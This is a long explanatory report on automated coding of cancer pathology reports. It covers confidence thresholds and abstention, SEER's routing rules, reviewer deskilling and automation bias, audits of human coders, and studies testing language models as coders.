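# Human Review of Automated Medical Coding as Reviewers Lose Practice

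## What is automated medical coding, and why does it need skilled reviewers?

Medical coding turns what clinicians write about a patient into codes from a standard list. If one doctor writes "heart attack" and another writes "acute MI", a coder gives both the same code, and a computer can then count the cases or price them. The best-known list is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains. Its eleventh revision took effect on 1 January 2022, according to WHO's *ICD11 Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), but much everyday coding still uses the tenth, ICD-10.

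*Automated Clinical Coding* (Dong, Falis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the American version of ICD-10 has around 68,000 diagnosis codes. It also reports that coders in Scotland's National Health Service handled about 60 cases a day, or seven to eight minutes a case, and that training an expert takes months or longer. British guidance splits the job into four steps. The coder analyses the record to work out what it means, locates the candidate code, assigns it and verifies it.

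In automated medical coding, software does most of those steps. An *automated coder* is software that reads a medical report and assigns standard codes to it. A *reviewer* is a trained person who codes the reports the software passes on, or checks the codes it assigned. Cancer registries, which record the tumours found in a hospital or a region, are convenient for studying this arrangement because their rules are public and the same few fields come up on every report.

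### One report, five codes

Registries use a companion to the main classification, WHO's *International Classification of Diseases for Oncology, 3rd Edition (ICD-O-3)*. It takes its codes for a tumour's location from ICD-10 and adds a five-digit code for the tumour itself. The first four digits give the histology, meaning the type of tissue or cell. The fifth, after a slash, gives the behaviour: benign (0), uncertain (1), in situ (2, cancer cells that have not yet invaded surrounding tissue) or malignant (3).

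Here is an invented pathology report: "Left lung, upper lobe, needle biopsy. Invasive adenocarcinoma, primary to the lung." The table gives its five codes, and the last column shows how many answers a research model could choose from for each. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) trained and tested this model on 1.04 million hand-coded pathology reports from SEER, the US National Cancer Institute's registry programme.

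| Field | What it records | Code for this report | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Organ where the tumour began | C34, lung | 70 |
| Subsite | Part of that organ | C341, upper lobe | 325 |
| Histology | Type of tissue or cell | 8140, adenocarcinoma | 599 |
| Behaviour | Whether it has invaded | /3, malignant | 4 |
| Laterality | Side of the body | 2, left | 7 |

Coding even this easy report takes some knowledge. Many cancers spread to the lung from elsewhere, so the coder first has to make sure that this one started there. *Solid Tumor Rules* (Dickie, Adams and colleagues, 2025), the manual that American registrars follow for most solid tumours, assigns C341 not only to the upper lobe but also to the "apex" and the "lingula", so a report may need that code even if it never mentions the upper lobe. The histology is 8140 only because the pathologist named no subtype; "acinar adenocarcinoma"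 would be 8551. Under the Kentucky Cancer Registry's (KCR) *Behavior Code* instructions, the pathologist's judgement of behaviour overrides even the combinations printed in ICD-O-3. Because the lungs are paired organs, KCR's *Laterality* instructions also require the coder to record which side the tumour is on.

If the diagnosis instead reads "non-small cell carcinoma, favors adenocarcinoma", the coder has to apply a different rule. Non-small cell carcinoma is a broad group that includes adenocarcinoma, and "favors" is on the manual's list of ambiguous terms. The coder may therefore enter 8140 only if a physician has confirmed adenocarcinoma or the patient is being treated for it. Otherwise the code is 8046, for the broad group. Yet weaker evidence can lead to the more specific code. If a scan is only "suspicious for adenocarcinoma" and the patient refuses further tests, Dickie and colleagues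 tell the coder to enter 8140, since no other histology is on record. A coder has to know these rules and when to look beyond the pathology report for the oncologist's notes.

### What a wrong code costs

*Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2024) explains that payments to American hospitals depend on patients' ICD codes, which place each stay in a Diagnosis Related Group with its own payment rate. A wrong main diagnosis can therefore change the payment for the whole stay, and authorities may treat some errors as fraud. The paper cites an estimate that coding errors and efforts to improve quality together cost the United States $25 billion a year. The *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, puts improper payments in Medicare's privately run plans at $23.67 billion, mostly because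 patients' records did not support the diagnoses submitted. CMS warns that this figure does not measure fraud. It is not a clean measure of coders' mistakes either, because a doctor's sparse notes can also leave a diagnosis unsupported.

Registry codes inform research and public policy. Hospital registries send their cases to central registries, which produce the regional and national figures (Seth, Beheshti and colleagues, 2026, *CRISS*). Health planners use those figures to allocate resources. A single digit in a code can determine whether a case is counted. Benign and borderline tumours are reportable when they arise in the brain and central nervous system (Adamo and Groves, 2025, *SEER Program Coding and Staging Manual 2025*), but elsewhere a tumour generally has to be in situ or malignant. SEER's archived training page *Breast* warns that coders have given a malignant behaviour code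 to breast cancer subtypes specific to in situ tumours. This error makes a tumour that has not spread appear in the statistics as an invasive cancer.

Researchers can lose access to a whole data field when its accuracy is in doubt. In 2015 the National Cancer Institute withdrew all the data on prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker for prostate cancer, from its SEER registries after finding inaccurate values, according to The ASCO Post's *National Cancer Institute Pulls PSA Data From SEER*. PSA is a laboratory value and not one of the five codes, but registrars copy it from the same records. SEER then audited the cases diagnosed in 2012 and found error rates well below what it had predicted. It corrected the values for 2004 to 2013 and released them again in April 2017, after researchers had gone about two years without the data.

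Software also tends to make mistakes in the same direction. When Dhaubhadel and colleagues made their model answer every time, it labelled at least 20 other lung and breast histologies as the most common ones, adenocarcinoma and ductal carcinoma. Such errors do not average out over a million reports, so they make rare cancers look rarer than they are.

### Letting the software leave reports uncoded

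The usual safeguard is to let the software code a report alone only when its confidence is above a set level, called the *threshold*. Suppose it gives "adenocarcinoma" a confidence of 0.98 for the easy report above and 0.61 for the one with "favors". With a threshold of 0.95, it codes the easy report and assigns no code to the other, which is called *abstention*. *Coverage* is the share of reports that the software codes alone, and *selective accuracy* is its accuracy on those reports. If 40 reports in 100 clear the threshold and 39 of the 40 codes are right, coverage is 40% and selective accuracy is 97.5%. Raising the threshold usually increases selective accuracy but reduces coverage.

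Dhaubhadel and colleagues' results show how many fewer reports a model may code fully when it abstains to improve accuracy. Without abstention, their model got all five fields right on 52.2% of reports. They then tuned it to be right at least 97% of the time when it answered. It met that target but coded all five fields on only about 13% of reports. It abstained on 0.3% of reports for behaviour and 78.5% for histology. The model learns "no answer" as an extra option during training, whereas a simpler system would apply a cut-off to a finished score, but the trade-off is the same. Their network is an older type than the language models of 2026, so these figures illustrate the trade-off rather than a limit of the technology.

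*Deferral* means handing a case to a person, ideally because that person is more likely to get it right. Abstention usually triggers deferral, but a person won't necessarily do better on a case where the software has low confidence. Deferral makes sense for a report with the phrase "favors adenocarcinoma", because a reviewer can check the oncologist's notes and a program that reads one pathology report at a time cannot. It doesn't help if the biopsy was too small for anyone to classify.

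### Coding what is left, checking what is done

Reviewers can have either of two jobs, and many will do both. One is coding the reports that the software leaves uncoded. The reviewer starts from a blank field and goes through all four steps, so this is real coding practice, but only on cases that were hard for the software. Among lung cancers, the model of Dhaubhadel and colleagues abstained on 99.2% of reports with the broad non-small cell code and on 58.7% of small cell carcinomas, which are easier to tell apart. A new reviewer who coded only the reports left by the software would see the exceptions before having a firm idea of the ordinary case.

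How much the reports handed to reviewers differ from ordinary work depends on coverage, the share of reports the model codes itself. Ductal carcinoma makes up 73% of the breast cancer reports in that study, and based on the model's abstention rates, it would still make up about 63% of those handed to reviewers. A reviewer working behind this model would therefore still see common cancers regularly. As coverage rises, reviewers receive fewer reports, and the straightforward ones can be expected to drop out first.

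The other job is checking codes that the software has already assigned. The first three steps are done and only "verify" remains. At 97% selective accuracy, about three in every 100 codes are wrong, so a reviewer who approves all 100 unread will be right about 97% of the time. This makes it hard to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one by their approvals. Reviewers also get little practice in finding errors, and they get less as the software improves, since at 99.5% accuracy only one code in 200 is wrong.

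Reviewers cannot detect some of those errors by comparing the model's code with the report on the screen. In one breast cancer case published by Dhaubhadel and colleagues, the report describes invasive ductal carcinoma, and the model coded it that way. The registry's code was for a mixed ductal and lobular tumour, possibly because the registrar had used other documents.

### Bainbridge's argument

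People suspected that such work erodes the skills of those who do it long before automated coders existed. Bainbridge (1983) raised this concern in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about industrial plants where an operator stood by while the controls ran automatically. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates everything they know how to automate. The operator is left with the remaining tasks, and must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

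Operators need skill to take over, and Bainbridge argued that they had kept up that skill by running the plant. Physical skills deteriorate without use. Knowledge suffers too, because people quickly recall only what they recall often, and because they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. A formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore now be an inexperienced one. Yet that operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than average. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

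Bainbridge also cited laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators are also asked to judge whether the automatic system is doing its job well, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than they do. Bainbridge therefore suggested, as perhaps the final irony, that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

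Bainbridge's argument rests on scattered evidence and includes no measurements of its own, and parts of it do not fit coding. Registrars do not have to stabilise a process within seconds or time manual adjustments finely. But the account of how knowledge fades without use and checking turns into a formality does apply to them. Bainbridge also noted that these problems do not arise where alarms are frequent, because operators then get plenty of experience in their normal work. Registrars get similar practice if their software codes 13% of reports, but may not if it codes 95%.

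### Three ways to approve a wrong code

Suppose the automated coder assigns 8140 to the "favors adenocarcinoma" report, but no physician has confirmed that diagnosis and the patient has not been treated for it. The correct code is 8046. Three reviewers approve 8140, each for a different reason.

Anna used to know the rule about ambiguous terms but has not applied it for a year and has forgotten it. This is *deskilling*, the loss of a skill a person once had because software now does the work that exercised it. It would show in her *unaided accuracy*, which is how often she is right when she sees no output from the software. (A recruit who never learned the rule would fail the same test, without having lost anything.)

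Ben knows the rule and would have entered 8046 in an empty field, but he saw 8140 already filled in and let it stand. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept wrong software output or to miss what the software fails to flag. Parasuraman and Riley described how overreliance on automation leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. In a later review, published in 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in both experts and novices, and found that training and instructions did not prevent it.

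Carla knows the rule and was on her guard, but she had not followed the case. Her screen showed only the pathology report, and she assumed that an oncologist had confirmed the diagnosis. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A registrar who builds up a patient's record document by document gets a similar feel for the case, which a reviewer who checks only one field lacks.

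Anna, Ben and Carla all leave the same wrong code in place, so counting missed errors will not distinguish between them. *Blind recoding*, which means coding a report again without seeing its existing code, is more informative. If all three get the full record and no code, Ben and Carla should code it correctly, while Anna should still fail. If 8140 is shown again beside the full record, Carla should catch the error, but Ben may not. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) draws the same distinctions and cautions that the evidence of weaker unaided performance in colonoscopy and aviation does not isolate the mechanism.

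The remedies also differ, and they depend on three choices that someone makes, deliberately or by default, whenever a registry installs an automated coder. The first is the threshold, which determines how many reports people review and which ones, and so affects their practice as well as the error rate. The second is the design of the reviewer's screen, which determines whether Ben sees 8140 before he has made up his own mind and whether Carla can open the oncologist's notes. The third is the practice reviewers get without the software, including on easy reports it could have coded alone. Anna lacked this practice. At the Scottish pace of seven to eight minutes a case, twenty practice reports a week would take a reviewer about two and a half hours.

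## Which reports does a cancer registry let software code alone?

Most of SEER's registries, and several outside the programme, process their records in a shared data system, SEER*DMS. Two programs there process each electronic pathology report before anyone opens it. One predicts *reportability*, meaning whether the report concerns a cancer that the registry has to collect. The other is an automated coder. Both come from MOSSAIC, a joint project of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) and the US Department of Energy. SEER publishes the rules for what happens next in *Screening for Reportability* (2025), a chapter of the system's manual dated 1 December 2025.

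Pathology reports need to be coded because most arrive as plain text. Abstracts, the case summaries that hospital registrars compile from a patient's whole record, already have codes. For death certificates, SEER*DMS uses fixed rules to derive the codes from the listed causes of death. Imaging reports are also text, but the MOSSAIC programs cannot yet process them.

### The route of one report

The invented lung report describes an invasive adenocarcinoma in the left upper lobe, primary to the lung. The prediction that matters first is whether the report is reportable. If the program marks a report non-reportable, SEER*DMS uses the report to update the patient's follow-up information, and the report then leaves the workflow without codes. The program should mark this report reportable because it describes a plain lung cancer.

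The automated coder returns six true-or-false flags. One covers the whole report and is true when the software's confidence is at its highest level. The other five cover individual fields (site, subsite, histology, behaviour and laterality). If the report-wide flag is true, SEER*DMS enters the codes and no reviewer has to open the report. SEER puts accuracy for these reports above 97%, both for each field and for all fields combined.

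If the report-wide flag is false but the field-level flags for site, histology, behaviour and laterality are all true, SEER*DMS still codes most such reports and sends a random sample to reviewers for quality control. SEER calls the software "extremely accurate" in this second tier but gives no percentage. If any of those four flags is false, the report goes to a manual screening task, where a reviewer reads the text alongside the software's best guesses and either enters the codes or marks the report non-reportable.

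If only the subsite is missing, the system can still code the report without a person. It adds a 9 to the three-character site code, so C34 becomes C349, lung with no part specified. On the invented report, this would leave out the upper lobe even though the pathologist named it. Seven site groups, including the liver, have no such "unspecified" code, so a reviewer has to choose, for example between the liver itself (C220) and the bile ducts inside it (C221).

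Registries can also ask for certain combinations of site and histology to go to a reviewer every time (SEER keeps the details in the system's help pages, not in the manual). This is the only rule that guarantees human review of a type of report however high the automated coder's confidence is. A registry could in principle use it to keep reviewers in practice on a common cancer, as well as to make sure a person reviews the difficult ones.

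Once a report has codes, a separate set of rules compares them with the registry's list of reportable diseases. A wrong behaviour code from the automated coder can therefore remove a case without anyone deciding to remove it.

| What the software predicts | What happens to the report | Does a person check it at this stage? |
|---|---|---|
| Not reportable | It leaves the workflow uncoded | Only if the registry chooses to sample |
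| Reportable, report-wide flag true | SEER*DMS enters the codes | The manual mentions no sample |
| Reportable, only the field-level flags true | SEER*DMS enters the codes on most | Yes, for a random sample |
| Reportable, a required field-level flag false | It goes to manual screening | Yes |
| A combination on the registry's manual list | It goes to manual screening | Yes |

### What "above 97%" could mean

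"All fields combined" is ambiguous. It may mean the share of reports on which every field is right. If so, fewer than three reports in 100 contain an error, and the claim about each field follows, since no single field can be wrong more often than that.

It may instead be an average over the fields, which is a much weaker claim. If each of the five fields is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right on 0.97⁵ = 86% of reports, and about one report in seven has a mistake. The first reading seems more likely, because a separate report-wide flag would have little purpose if five confident fields already made a confident report. But the same arithmetic is a reason to publish a figure for the second tier, which relies on the field-level flags alone.

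### Where nobody looks

The manual mentions random sampling only for the second tier. A flowchart in SEER's *NCI-DOE Tools* (2023), from a workshop for the system's users, includes a "QC selection (10%)" that seems to belong to the same tier. A registry may well run its own checks, but under the published rules nobody routinely tests the reports on which the software is most confident. If the software wrongly assigned 8140 to the "favors adenocarcinoma" report and the report-wide flag was true, neither Anna, Ben nor Carla would review it.

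Exempting a 97% tier from review so that reviewers can focus on doubtful reports would make sense if accuracy stayed at the level developers measured, but there is direct evidence that it can change. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (Hands, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied the reportability program at the Kentucky Cancer Registry. The version in use there was trained on Seattle's reports and was 98.6% accurate in Seattle. On a Kentucky test set, it passed 18.3% of the non-reportable reports on to staff.

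The researchers then reran this version on laboratory messages it had earlier rejected, and it marked 1.8% of them as reportable. The model had not changed, but routine software updates and changes in the data laboratories sent had altered the text extracted from the same messages. These results concern reportability, not the five codes, but the automated coder depends on extracted text in the same way. A registry would detect this problem if it reviewed a small random sample of the top tier.

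Someone may still notice a wrong code later. When SEER*DMS accepts a pathology report as reportable, it opens a lead that normally stays open until the hospital sends an abstract. The registrar who wrote the abstract coded the tumour from the full record, so staff who combine the abstract with the report can see whether the codes disagree. In notes on an older generation of auto-coding, SEER (2016) described these staff as also looking at the report's text and treating automatic codes as "suspicious".

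That second look is becoming less certain to happen. By 2023 SEER was introducing rules to match reports to existing tumours by site, histology, laterality and dates. Some cases also never get an abstract, and registry staff can then create a tumour record from the pathology report alone.

A wrong rejection is harder to find because it leaves no open lead or task. The hospital may still send an abstract, but nothing in the registry would prompt staff to ask for one. Registries have also given the software more authority to reject reports. In January 2024, registries with unfiltered feeds used the reportability program to decide which reports their staff should read first, according to the minutes of a users' meeting (SEER, 2024). Under the 2025 manual, reports that the program predicts are not reportable leave the coding workflow.

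Hands and colleagues had two registrars read 600 Kentucky reports independently, without the existing labels, and a third settle their disagreements. The sample included 243 reports that the Seattle-trained version had rejected and no person had read. None was reportable, which is reassuring about how many cancers are missed this way, but the sample is small. If 1.2% of all rejected reports were reportable, a sample of 243 would still contain none about one time in 20. The study's test set held roughly 200,000 rejected reports, so the result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 2,500 missed reports.

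The same researchers trained a new version on Kentucky's own reports. It rejected 478 reports that carried a reportable label, or 0.3% of all such reports. The researchers read 30 of these and found nothing reportable in 26, so most of the apparent misses were labeling errors. The four real misses all involved rare conditions: a benign brain condition, an unusual head and neck cancer, a condition of the renal pelvis and a malignant cervical condition. The miss rate was 0.01% for breast cancer and 0.05% for lung cancer, and it was highest for sites such as the tongue, mouth and gum. A registry can therefore have a low overall miss rate and still undercount the cancers on which it has least data. These figures also exclude any misses by an earlier filter, which every report with a reportable label had already passed.

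The researchers deliberately accepted more irrelevant reports to keep the miss rate low. They penalised missed cancers more heavily during training and, among the versions that passed under 10% of non-reportable reports, picked the one with the fewest misses. Compared with a version trained without the penalty, the chosen version sent reviewers about 20,000 more irrelevant reports from the test set and avoided about 3,200 apparent misses.

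The Georgia registry ran a similar check on a different filter, a free program from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to minutes from May 2024 (SEER, 2024). The CDC program marked 17,124 of 201,597 reports non-reportable, and the registry had earlier made the same decision on about 97% of them. After staff reviewed the disagreements, 123 of the rejected reports (0.7%) still looked like cancers that the program would have missed. Georgia could run this check only because it still had the reports and its own decisions on them.

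Often a registry has neither, since many hospitals and laboratories filter their reports before sending them. Inspirata, a company that sells such a filter, advertises that it catches 99% of reportable cancers and correctly rejects 98% of other reports. A registry cannot verify the first figure from the reports it receives. Until November 2023, Kentucky never received the reports that a third-party filter had rejected, and Hands and colleagues describe that filter as a black box. If eight in 100 hospital reports are reportable, even a filter that performs as advertised will pass about two irrelevant reports for every eight reportable ones. Georgia's results with Inspirata's feed were close to this, with about 20% of the reports it received turning out not to be reportable.

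Registries can also remove the evidence themselves, because SEER*DMS lets them delete non-reportable reports automatically. They can set aside a random sample for review first, but they don't have to. Managers can also search the waiting reports by keyword and mark a whole batch non-reportable without opening each one, though SEER advises caution with this feature. At a users' meeting in April (SEER, 2025), the Utah registry asked whether it could select reports that mention a Pap test in one field and "no malignancy found" in another. That query seems safe enough, and reading thousands of such reports would teach a reviewer very little. But a person should occasionally read a few of the reports that a query like this removes, to check that it works as intended.

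Federal rules put little pressure on registries to sample the reports that software codes alone. *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project*, an entry in the US health department's inventory of AI systems, classes the project as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting. Federal policy at the time required extra safeguards, including continued monitoring, only for systems in those two classes. The classification is understandable because no patient's treatment depends on a registry code, but it leaves NCI and the registries to decide what to sample.

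### How much the software codes

Georgia, Utah and Louisiana were the first registries to use the automated coder, starting between May and August 2021, and by February 2023 it was running in 16 registries. In slides from March 2024, NCI reported that the coder handled 23–27% of pathology reports in 19 registries with over 98% accuracy. This saved about 14,000 person-hours a year, or around seven full-time jobs across all 19. NCI was aiming to have it code 50% of reports by the end of 2024.

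In the talk *AI in Medicine* that September, Hanson (2024), one of the project's two principal investigators, put the share of reports coded by software alone at about 32%, or some 270,000 reports, in 22 registries. Another slide in the talk repeats the older range of 23–27%, which makes the rise less certain. If the 32% is right and accuracy was exactly 98%, about 5,400 of those reports had an error that no reviewer saw at the coding stage.

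NCI and Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), which developed the models with other partners, do not seem to have announced whether they reached 50% or to have published a newer coverage figure. The December 2025 manual gives accuracy but not coverage. On an undated page, ORNL credits the automated coder with a critical role in cutting the delay between diagnosis and reporting from 22 months to 14, and gives two months as the next goal. The page does not separate the software's contribution from that of other changes. A two-month goal would be a strong reason to let the software code more reports alone.

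All these shares are well above the 13% of reports on which Dhaubhadel and colleagues' research model could code all five fields. Different routing rules probably explain part of the gap, since SEER*DMS can accept a report without a subsite and has a second tier. The production model also uses more data. According to Hanson, it learned from 2.5 million reports and considers the patient's other pathology reports for the same case when making its final predictions. If a biopsy report "favors" adenocarcinoma and the surgical report a month later confirms it, the software can use both, though it still cannot consult the oncologist's notes.

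A share of 32% means that about two reports in three still go to reviewers or are set aside as non-reportable. Reviewers' workload may not have fallen at all. In April 2025, SEER reported that the volume of pathology reports was still growing as new registries joined and laboratories began sending unfiltered feeds. The previous December, SEER (2024) had recorded high false positive rates from the reportability program, and those false positives go into the manual queue.

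The manual queue could also be used to train new coders. At the 2023 workshop, one participant proposed using the software's predictions to choose training cases, so that a trainee could concentrate on the rules for one cancer site at a time. This is sensible as long as the trainee also gets easy reports from outside the queue.

The model behind these figures is a hierarchical self-attention network, a smaller and older type than today's large language models. It is much weaker on rare cancers. Researchers often measure coding performance with F1, which combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model assigns. Hanson gives the model's histology F1 as 79% when every report counts equally and 33% when every histology code counts equally. Path-BigBird, a newer model that Oak Ridge trained from scratch on SEER reports, raised these figures only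 to 81% and 37%. The 2025 manual does not name the current model, but the registry's production filter in the 2026 Kentucky study was still a hierarchical self-attention network.

### Language models as coders

Large language models are the obvious candidates for raising coverage, and several groups tested them on registry work in 2026. The hardest test was *Automated Tumor International Classification of Diseases Coding of Real-World Pathology Reports* (2026), which ran five openly available models on 21,364 reports from a German hospital. The best F1 was 71.6% for the exact site code and 34.7% for the exact morphology code, which records the type of tumour. The best morphology score rose to 77.8% when only the first three characters were counted, so the models often identified the right group of tumours but the wrong type within it. Its conclusion was that such models can support expert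 coders but should not yet work unsupervised.

*Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on pathology reports, radiology reports and doctors' notes for 5,939 patients in North Carolina. The prompt included SEER's coding instructions. The best models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached an F1 of around 0.8 on fields such as laterality and stage, and slightly lower on site. The test did not include histology, the hardest field for automated coders.

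Results look better on narrower tasks. In *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports*, McPhaul, Kreimeyer and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial system running GPT-4.1 mini at Johns Hopkins. Its mean accuracy over seven fields was 96.7% on 330 pancreatic cancer reports, but every patient had the same broad type of tumour and most of the fields concerned stage or grade. Accuracy on the field closest to histology was 90.6%, and it fell to 82.4% on 34 breast cancer reports, a sample so small that each error lowers accuracy by about three percentage points.

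Accuracy can also fall when a system codes another institution's reports. *Digital Registrar* describes a system built on a model small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware. It matched the reference answers 92.0% of the time on internal reports and 77.5% on outside ones, although part of that drop came from fields that the outside reports did not mention.

These numbers and the registries' 97% do not show that the older model is better, because SEER's 97% covers only the reports on which the software was confident enough to answer. Hanson measured the effect of abstaining on a different task, deciding whether a report describes cancer that has spread. The older type of network had an F1 of 0.878 when it answered every time and 0.960 when it could abstain, which it did on 27% of reports. Llama 3, a small language model that had to answer every time, scored 0.825. Abstention therefore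 accounts for about 60% of the gap between 0.960 and 0.825. The network abstained more often on reports that described spread (48%) than on those that did not (18%).

The language models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Registries have other reasons to hesitate. Hands and colleagues mention strict privacy requirements, limited computing hardware and the lack of a scalable way to check the output of such models for invented answers.

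To decide which reports a language model could code alone, a registry would need to know the model's selective accuracy and coverage. None of these four studies reports them, but Fuchs and colleagues incidentally observed something close to abstention. The stronger models sometimes returned no value, with an explanation that the record lacked enough information, while the weaker ones were more likely to guess. The study scored missing answers as errors, although in a registry they would be a reason to send the case to a reviewer.

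## How accurate are human coders, and what do audits show?

Developers usually score an automated coder by comparing its codes with codes that people assigned. An accuracy of 97% then means that the software matched the person's code on 97% of reports, whether or not that code was right. Registries were checking the accuracy of human coders long before they had automated ones.

### How registries check their coders

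Audits usually check accuracy by *re-abstraction*, in which a second expert recodes the case from the patient's record and compares the result with the codes on file. IARC, WHO's cancer research agency, considers blind recoding the best check of accuracy. It also suggests a scale of error for each field, since a code can be slightly or badly wrong.

Georgia's cancer registry (GCR) describes its audit procedure in *Audits & Data Quality*. A regional coordinator chooses the cancer sites, the fields and the number of cases. The registry picks the cases at random, and the coordinator recodes them blind and sends the hospital a list of discrepancies. National standards require some mix of re-abstraction and casefinding (a search for cancers the hospital never reported) at each hospital at least once every five years, and a coder's skill could change a lot in that time.

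Audits take expert time, so registries limit what they audit. Fred Hutch, the centre that runs Seattle's registry, lists the items it considers most critical in *How to Use Audit Results to Improve Data Quality* (2023). The list includes site, histology and behaviour but not laterality. NAACCR (2022), the association of North American cancer registries, suggests auditing a single field or a few related ones. It also suggests that hospital registrars recode their own cases using only the text they submitted, to test whether that text supports the codes.

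Registries use re-abstraction to check the data and agreement studies to check the coders. In an agreement study, many people code the same records. In the studies described in NCI SEER's *Reliability Studies*, central and hospital registrars code the same real cases with the same reference books, and SEER compares their answers with a preferred answer. If agreement on an item falls below a set level, such as 85%, each registry's staff discuss it and can argue for a different answer. SEER finalizes the preferred answers only after this discussion.

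### How often two people agree

CIHI's *Data Quality Study of the 2015–2016 Discharge Abstract Database* (2016), from Canada's national health data agency, covered 2,152 patient charts from 19 hospitals. Four specialists recoded the charts before their software showed them the hospital's codes, then recorded a likely reason for each difference. They confirmed 89% of the significant diagnoses that the hospitals had reported. When the hospital and the specialist both recorded a condition, they chose the same code 92.8% of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives about 83%, so the specialists did not assign the same code to roughly one reported diagnosis in six.

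Agreement depended heavily on the condition. The specialists confirmed 97.0% of the cases that hospitals had coded as injuries during childbirth, but only 77.2% of those coded as sepsis that began in hospital. In some charts, it was unclear whether an infection started before or after admission, and other charts were incomplete or illegible. CIHI chose many of the charts because they involved conditions like these, so the results do not describe the average hospital stay.

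Agreement also depends on how precise the code has to be. In *Qualitative analysis of the coding of pathological data of cancer registry centers* (Jahani, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2023), registry experts in northern Iran recoded reports that pathology centres had sent in. On the 615 reports that already had a site code, the experts and the centres agreed on the broad group, such as digestive organs, 93% of the time, but on the exact code only 62% of the time. They agreed on 99% of tumour types, but the categories were as broad as "carcinoma" and "lymphoma", and coding every tumour as "carcinoma" would have been right about 94% of the time.

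Human coders also have difficulty with histological subtypes. *Accuracy of kidney cancer diagnosis and histological subtype* compared a Canadian provincial registry with the original pathology reports and found that 15.4% of diagnoses did not match. In nearly half of those cases, the pathologist had given too little information. In the rest, about 8% of all diagnoses, the coder had misread the report or made a coding error.

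The CDC compared human coders with software on the same task in *Machine Learning for Medical Coding in Healthcare Surveys* (Lucas, Hadley and colleagues, 2021), using a national survey of emergency department visits. A second coder independently codes a random sample of at least 10% of the survey's records, and an adjudicator settles any differences. The researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of codes two lists share divided by the number of distinct codes across both. If one coder enters A and B and the other enters A and C, the coefficient is 1/3.

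| Study | What the two people coded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIHI | Exact diagnosis code, where both recorded the condition | 92.8% |
| CIHI | Sepsis that began in hospital | 77.2% |
| Jahani and colleagues | Tumour site, broad group | 93% |
| Jahani and colleagues | Tumour site, exact code | 62% |
| *Accuracy of kidney cancer diagnosis and histological subtype* | Kidney cancer subtype | 84.6% |
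| Lucas and colleagues | Diagnosis, first three characters | 0.88 (Jaccard) |
| Lucas and colleagues | Patient's reason for the visit | 0.83 (Jaccard) |
| Lucas and colleagues | Cause of injury, first three characters | 0.50 (Jaccard) |

Agreement between the CDC model and the human codes was lower than agreement between two trained coders on all three tasks, at 0.78 for diagnosis, 0.67 for reason for visit and 0.28 for cause of injury. The model was a simple statistical one that a current language model would probably beat. The human figures will stay useful longer, because they show how much of the model's shortfall comes from the task. On cause of injury, the two coders reached only 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement. They worked from entries no longer than a sentence, without the patient's full record.

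Human coders' accuracy varies between studies, so no single figure describes it. A systematic review of 32 studies, cited in *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives* (Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues, 2026), found a median accuracy of 80.3% for main diagnosis codes. Accuracy ranged from 63.3% to 94.1% in the middle half of the studies.

### Diagnoses that nobody coded

A missing code is harder to find than a wrong one because the record contains no code to check. To find missing codes, Edin and colleagues trained a model on the records of 1.8 million patients in eastern Denmark, coded by medical secretaries and physicians, and ran it on another 270,000 patients. They then examined three conditions that usually appear as secondary diagnoses, meaning conditions other than the main reason for the stay. For each condition, they lowered the model's confidence threshold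 for reporting it and read 50 of the cases that the model had found but nobody had coded.

| Condition | Cases coded by staff | Further cases found by the model | Share of the 50 that the researchers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide attempts | 389 | 917 | 86% |
| Overweight and obesity | 4,870 | 6,551 | 76% |
| High blood pressure | 23,510 | 25,529 | 84% |

If 86% holds for all 917 cases of self-harm, staff missed about 790 and coded 389, or one case in three. The researchers checked only 50 cases, so the true percentage could be anywhere from about 73% to 94%. The check was also not blind, since they could see which words had led the model to its answer. Two of the paper's authors work for a company that sells coding software. The paper's introduction gives a lower range for the three conditions (66–72%), but even at 66%, staff would have missed more cases of self-harm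 than they coded.

The researchers suspect that money and time explain the omissions. Danish hospitals are paid mainly for main diagnoses and procedures, and the codes for self-harm do not affect payment. Danish emergency departments recorded a median of two codes per patient, compared with 14 at a Boston hospital in a system that pays for every diagnosis.

The model reproduced the staff's undercoding of self-harm. It based its predictions on phrases such as "suicide attempt" but still gave these cases low confidence, apparently because staff had so often left similar cases uncoded. At the standard cut-off, it found only 21.3% of the self-harm cases that staff had coded, compared with 64.5% at a much lower cut-off. Low confidence can therefore result from people rarely recording a condition rather than from unclear text, which is a problem for any system that uses confidence to decide which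 cases need human review.

Cancer registries are less prone to this kind of omission because every field is expected to have an answer. A closer parallel is the use of a vague code when a precise one was available. The Danish researchers read 50 records in which staff had coded diabetes without a type and the model had predicted one. In 37 of them, the type appeared in the notes, though usually only once, deep in a long document.

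### Six hundred reports in Kentucky

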